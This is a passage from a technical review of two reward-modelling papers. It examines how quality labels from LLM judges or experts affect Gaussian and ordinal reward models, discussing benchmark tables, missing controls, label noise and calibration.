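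Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to identification, meaning that the labels fix the level and scale of r and s. But identification cannot directly raise accuracy on pairs. As shown earlier, changing the level or the common scale leaves every preference probability unchanged, so a Gaussian model without quality labels can make the same predictions as one with them. Neither change affects best-of-N selection, because both preserve the order of the responses, whether a developer ranks them by r or by a quantile.

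The labels must therefore help in some other way. They may add information about which responses are good, or regularise training by discouraging the model from fitting its data too closely.

Regularisation could explain much of the improvement in cross-entropy. A Gaussian model gives a near-certain prediction for a pair only when the gap in r is several times as large as s. The anchor loss heavily penalises such extreme values when the label disagrees with them. If a response is labelled "normal" but its mean lies three standard deviations above the upper threshold, its loss is about 6.6, compared with 0.7 if the mean lies exactly on the threshold. The labels can therefore reduce a model's overconfidence even when they contain little new information about which response is better.

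The accuracy gains seem to come more from information transferred from the scorer. On RewardBench, all three scorers were more accurate than the models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer3 without quality labels. Skywork was the most accurate scorer, and at 1 billion parameters its labels gave the best or joint best result of the three on every dataset. On HelpSteer2 at 8 billion parameters, the plain Gaussian model was already more accurate than either DeepSeek judge, and the labels made little difference.

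Simple imitation does not explain all the results, however. V4-Pro is a better judge than V4-Flash on RewardBench, at 86.1 percent against 81.7, but the V4-Flash labels gave better results on MultiPref at all three sizes and on HelpSteer3 at both sizes in the table. Accuracy on benchmark pairs may be a poor guide to how well a judge sorts single responses into classes. V4-Flash may also have come out ahead by chance, since there were only five comparisons and no repeated runs.

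One 3B model, trained on HelpSteer3 with V4-Flash labels, outperformed its scorer. It reached 83.8 percent, compared with 81.7 for V4-Flash and 79.4 for the best model without quality labels. This can happen when the human annotators and the judge make different mistakes, because each source of supervision can correct some of the other's errors. Three 8B models also outperformed their scorers, but two of them were trained on HelpSteer2, where the plain Gaussian model had done so without quality labels.

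### Fewer labels and noisier labels

The labels don't have to cover the whole dataset. Fang and colleagues varied the share of labels available to the 1B models from 10 to 100 percent. With half the labels, the models still beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench, and their accuracy dropped only slightly. If this holds for larger models, a developer could halve the cost of scoring.

The result was somewhat different in their simulation, where the model kept improving as the share of labels rose to 100 percent. They represented each prompt and each response by ten random numbers, set the true mean and standard deviation of quality with fixed formulas, and trained small networks on 10,000 simulated examples, repeating this with 20 random seeds. The continued improvement also suggests that the labels supply information. Because the simulation drew each label at random from the response's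 true quality distribution, the label was extra evidence about that response, much like another vote.

The model with labels stayed ahead of the Gaussian model without them even when up to 40 percent of the labels were moved to a random wrong class. This is only limited reassurance, because random errors preserve the average order of the classes. If bad, normal and good count as 0, 1 and 2, then with 40 percent of labels wrong, the average label is 0.6 for bad responses, 1.0 for normal ones and 1.4 for good ones. With enough data, a model can still learn which responses are better.

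An LLM judge's errors are often systematic, so more data does not average them out. A more realistic test would raise the class of, for example, all long responses or all responses from one model family, and measure how far the reward model reproduces the error.

### The missing control

Fang and colleagues did not test the same quality labels with a model that predicts no standard deviation, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the Gaussian model and how much any reward model would get from the extra labels.

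A developer could easily run this control by fixing s at the same value for every response and keeping the two thresholds, the anchor loss and everything else unchanged. If this model did as well as the full one, the gain would not require the learned standard deviation. If it did clearly worse, the labels and the learned standard deviation would be useful together.

A second control could subtract each prompt's average score before cutting the scores into labels. This would remove most of the information about the scores' overall level but preserve which response to a prompt scored higher. If these labels raised pairwise accuracy just as much, the gain would come from the scorer's comparisons, and a developer could get it by adding the scorer's preferences to the human votes. A third control could shuffle the labels at random among the responses to show how much regularisation contributes.

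### Labels from an LLM in the ordinal model

Chen and colleagues trained their ordinal model, which assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, on 130,000 samples. They started from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and trained each with and without quality labels. GPT-4o made the labels, with corrections for wrong answers in mathematics and coding. Each table cell gives the result in percent without labels, then with them. PPE Correctness tests whether a model prefers verifiably correct answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

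| Model size | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87.8, 86.2 | 61.1, 62.3 | 61.3, 62.4 | 71.5, 70.1 |
| 14B | 89.3, 87.3 | 63.0, 63.4 | 64.3, 65.6 | 73.8, 72.8 |
| 32B | 91.3, 88.9 | 63.9, 64.6 | 66.1, 67.3 | 75.6, 74.8 |
| 72B | 89.3, 89.1 | 65.1, 65.3 | 64.3, 66.4 | 73.5, 74.2 |

The labels raised accuracy on both PPE benchmarks at every model size, but lowered it on RewardBench at every size and on RMB at three of the four sizes. Average accuracy across the four benchmarks fell slightly for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 points for the largest. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models, which must therefore come mainly from other parts of the method.

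The gain on PPE Correctness again suggests that the labels added information. The corrections in mathematics and coding gave the labels facts that the preference pairs may have lacked. Accuracy on the mathematics part rose at all four model sizes, for example from 73.2 to 76.8 percent at 32 billion parameters.

The detailed RewardBench results do not support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the losses elsewhere come from errors in the GPT-4o labels on tasks without verifiable answers. Nearly the whole drop at 32 billion parameters comes from the reasoning score, which fell from 96.7 to 88.4 percent, while the chat and safety scores changed by less than 2 points. The reasoning score also fell by 5.7 to 11.6 points at the other sizes. RewardBench includes pairs of correct and buggy code, where the better answer is verifiable.

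Overlap between training and test data may have affected the RewardBench results. Chen and colleagues consider the benchmark contaminated and also report averages without it. The labels raised those averages by 0.3 to 1.0 points. If the training pairs resembled the test pairs, a model trained only on preferences might have fitted them more closely, but the paper does not test this.

### Labels from experts

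Results were more consistent in the role-play experiment, in which experts assigned the classes. Chen and colleagues trained 7B models on 31,000 labelled role-play examples, either alone or with an equal amount of general preference data that had no quality labels. They tested the models on 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The table gives the results in percent for models trained on both kinds of data.

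| Model | Better response of a pair scores higher | Top-scoring response is good | Top-scoring response is not bad | Lowest-scoring response is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 68.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 86.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by the labels | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 87.2 |
| Ordinal model without labels | 74.4 | 54.1 | 56.1 | 87.8 |
| Ordinal model with labels | 75.8 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

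The labels improved the ordinal model on all four measures, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. With role-play data alone, the gains were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Adding the general preference pairs helped more than the labels did, raising the labelled model's average over the four measures from 65.4 to 70.2. Experts and GPT-4o labelled different kinds of data, so the experiment doesn't show that expert labels would have prevented the losses on RewardBench.

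The weighted Bradley–Terry model is the closest thing in either paper to the missing control. It gives each response a single number and uses the labels to weight each pair's loss. The weight is 1 if both responses have the same class, 3 if their classes are neighbours, and 10 if one response is good and the other bad. This weighting raised the Bradley–Terry average by 1.6 points, from 66.3 to 67.9. The labels raised the ordinal model's average by 2.1 points, so an ordinary reward model got much of the same benefit.

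The comparison is still incomplete because the weights depend only on the distance between two classes. A pair of good responses has the same weight as a pair of bad ones, so the Bradley–Terry model does not learn the absolute quality of the responses.

Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary three-class classifiers on the general-domain labels. The better of two versions, which turned the class probabilities into an average score, reached 70.6 percent over the four main benchmarks, compared with 73.9 percent for the 32B ordinal model with labels and 74.2 percent without them. Coarse labels are therefore a poor substitute for comparisons when ranking responses.

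### Whether the models learn the level

Chen and colleagues showed indirectly that the four benchmarks depend little on the level of the scores. When they changed the rating ranges for the three classes to 0–3, 4–5 and 6–9, the benchmark average moved by only 0.1 points.

Their calibration test comes closer to measuring the level. They grouped the model's ratings of RewardBench responses into bad, normal and good, and compared them with classes that GPT-4o and people had verified. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions. For example, if the model is 90 percent confident about a group and 80 percent of those predictions are right, the gap is 10 points. The error was 26.7 percent for the original Qwen model, 10.6 percent after training on preferences, and 5.2 percent after training on both preferences and quality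 labels.

In the same calibration test, the ordinal model's accuracy is 81.0 percent without labels and 90.9 percent with them. In the main results, however, the labels lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3 to 88.9 percent. The paper does not define accuracy for the calibration test, but it is probably the share of single responses placed in the right class, while the main results count correctly ordered pairs. If so, the labels made the model better at recognising how good a response is and slightly worse at choosing the better of two. The gain of nearly 10 points may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o made the training labels and also helped to verify the test classes.

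In a smaller test, experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The 32B model without labels generally rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. The model with labels rated most good responses between 7 and 9 and most bad ones between 1 and 3. These were easy cases, so the test shows little about responses near the thresholds.

For example, a Bradley–Terry model gave −1.12 to a correct answer to a grammar question and −0.39 to a wrong answer about exponents, so no single threshold could accept the first and reject the second. The ordinal model put them in the right order even without labels, scoring them 6.76 and 3.84. With labels, the scores were further apart, at 8.14 and 2.05.

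Neither paper tests the most obvious use of a correct level, which is selecting the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts. The selection experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, described in the first section, could serve as a template for such a test.

No independent group appears to have repeated either paper's experiments. The closest outside evidence is from *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared several kinds of reward models that produce uncertainty estimates. Fine-tuned base models gave higher accuracy, but no method was best in every case. The benefit of quality labels therefore probably varies with the base model and dataset, and a developer would need to train at least one matched model without the labels to measure it.
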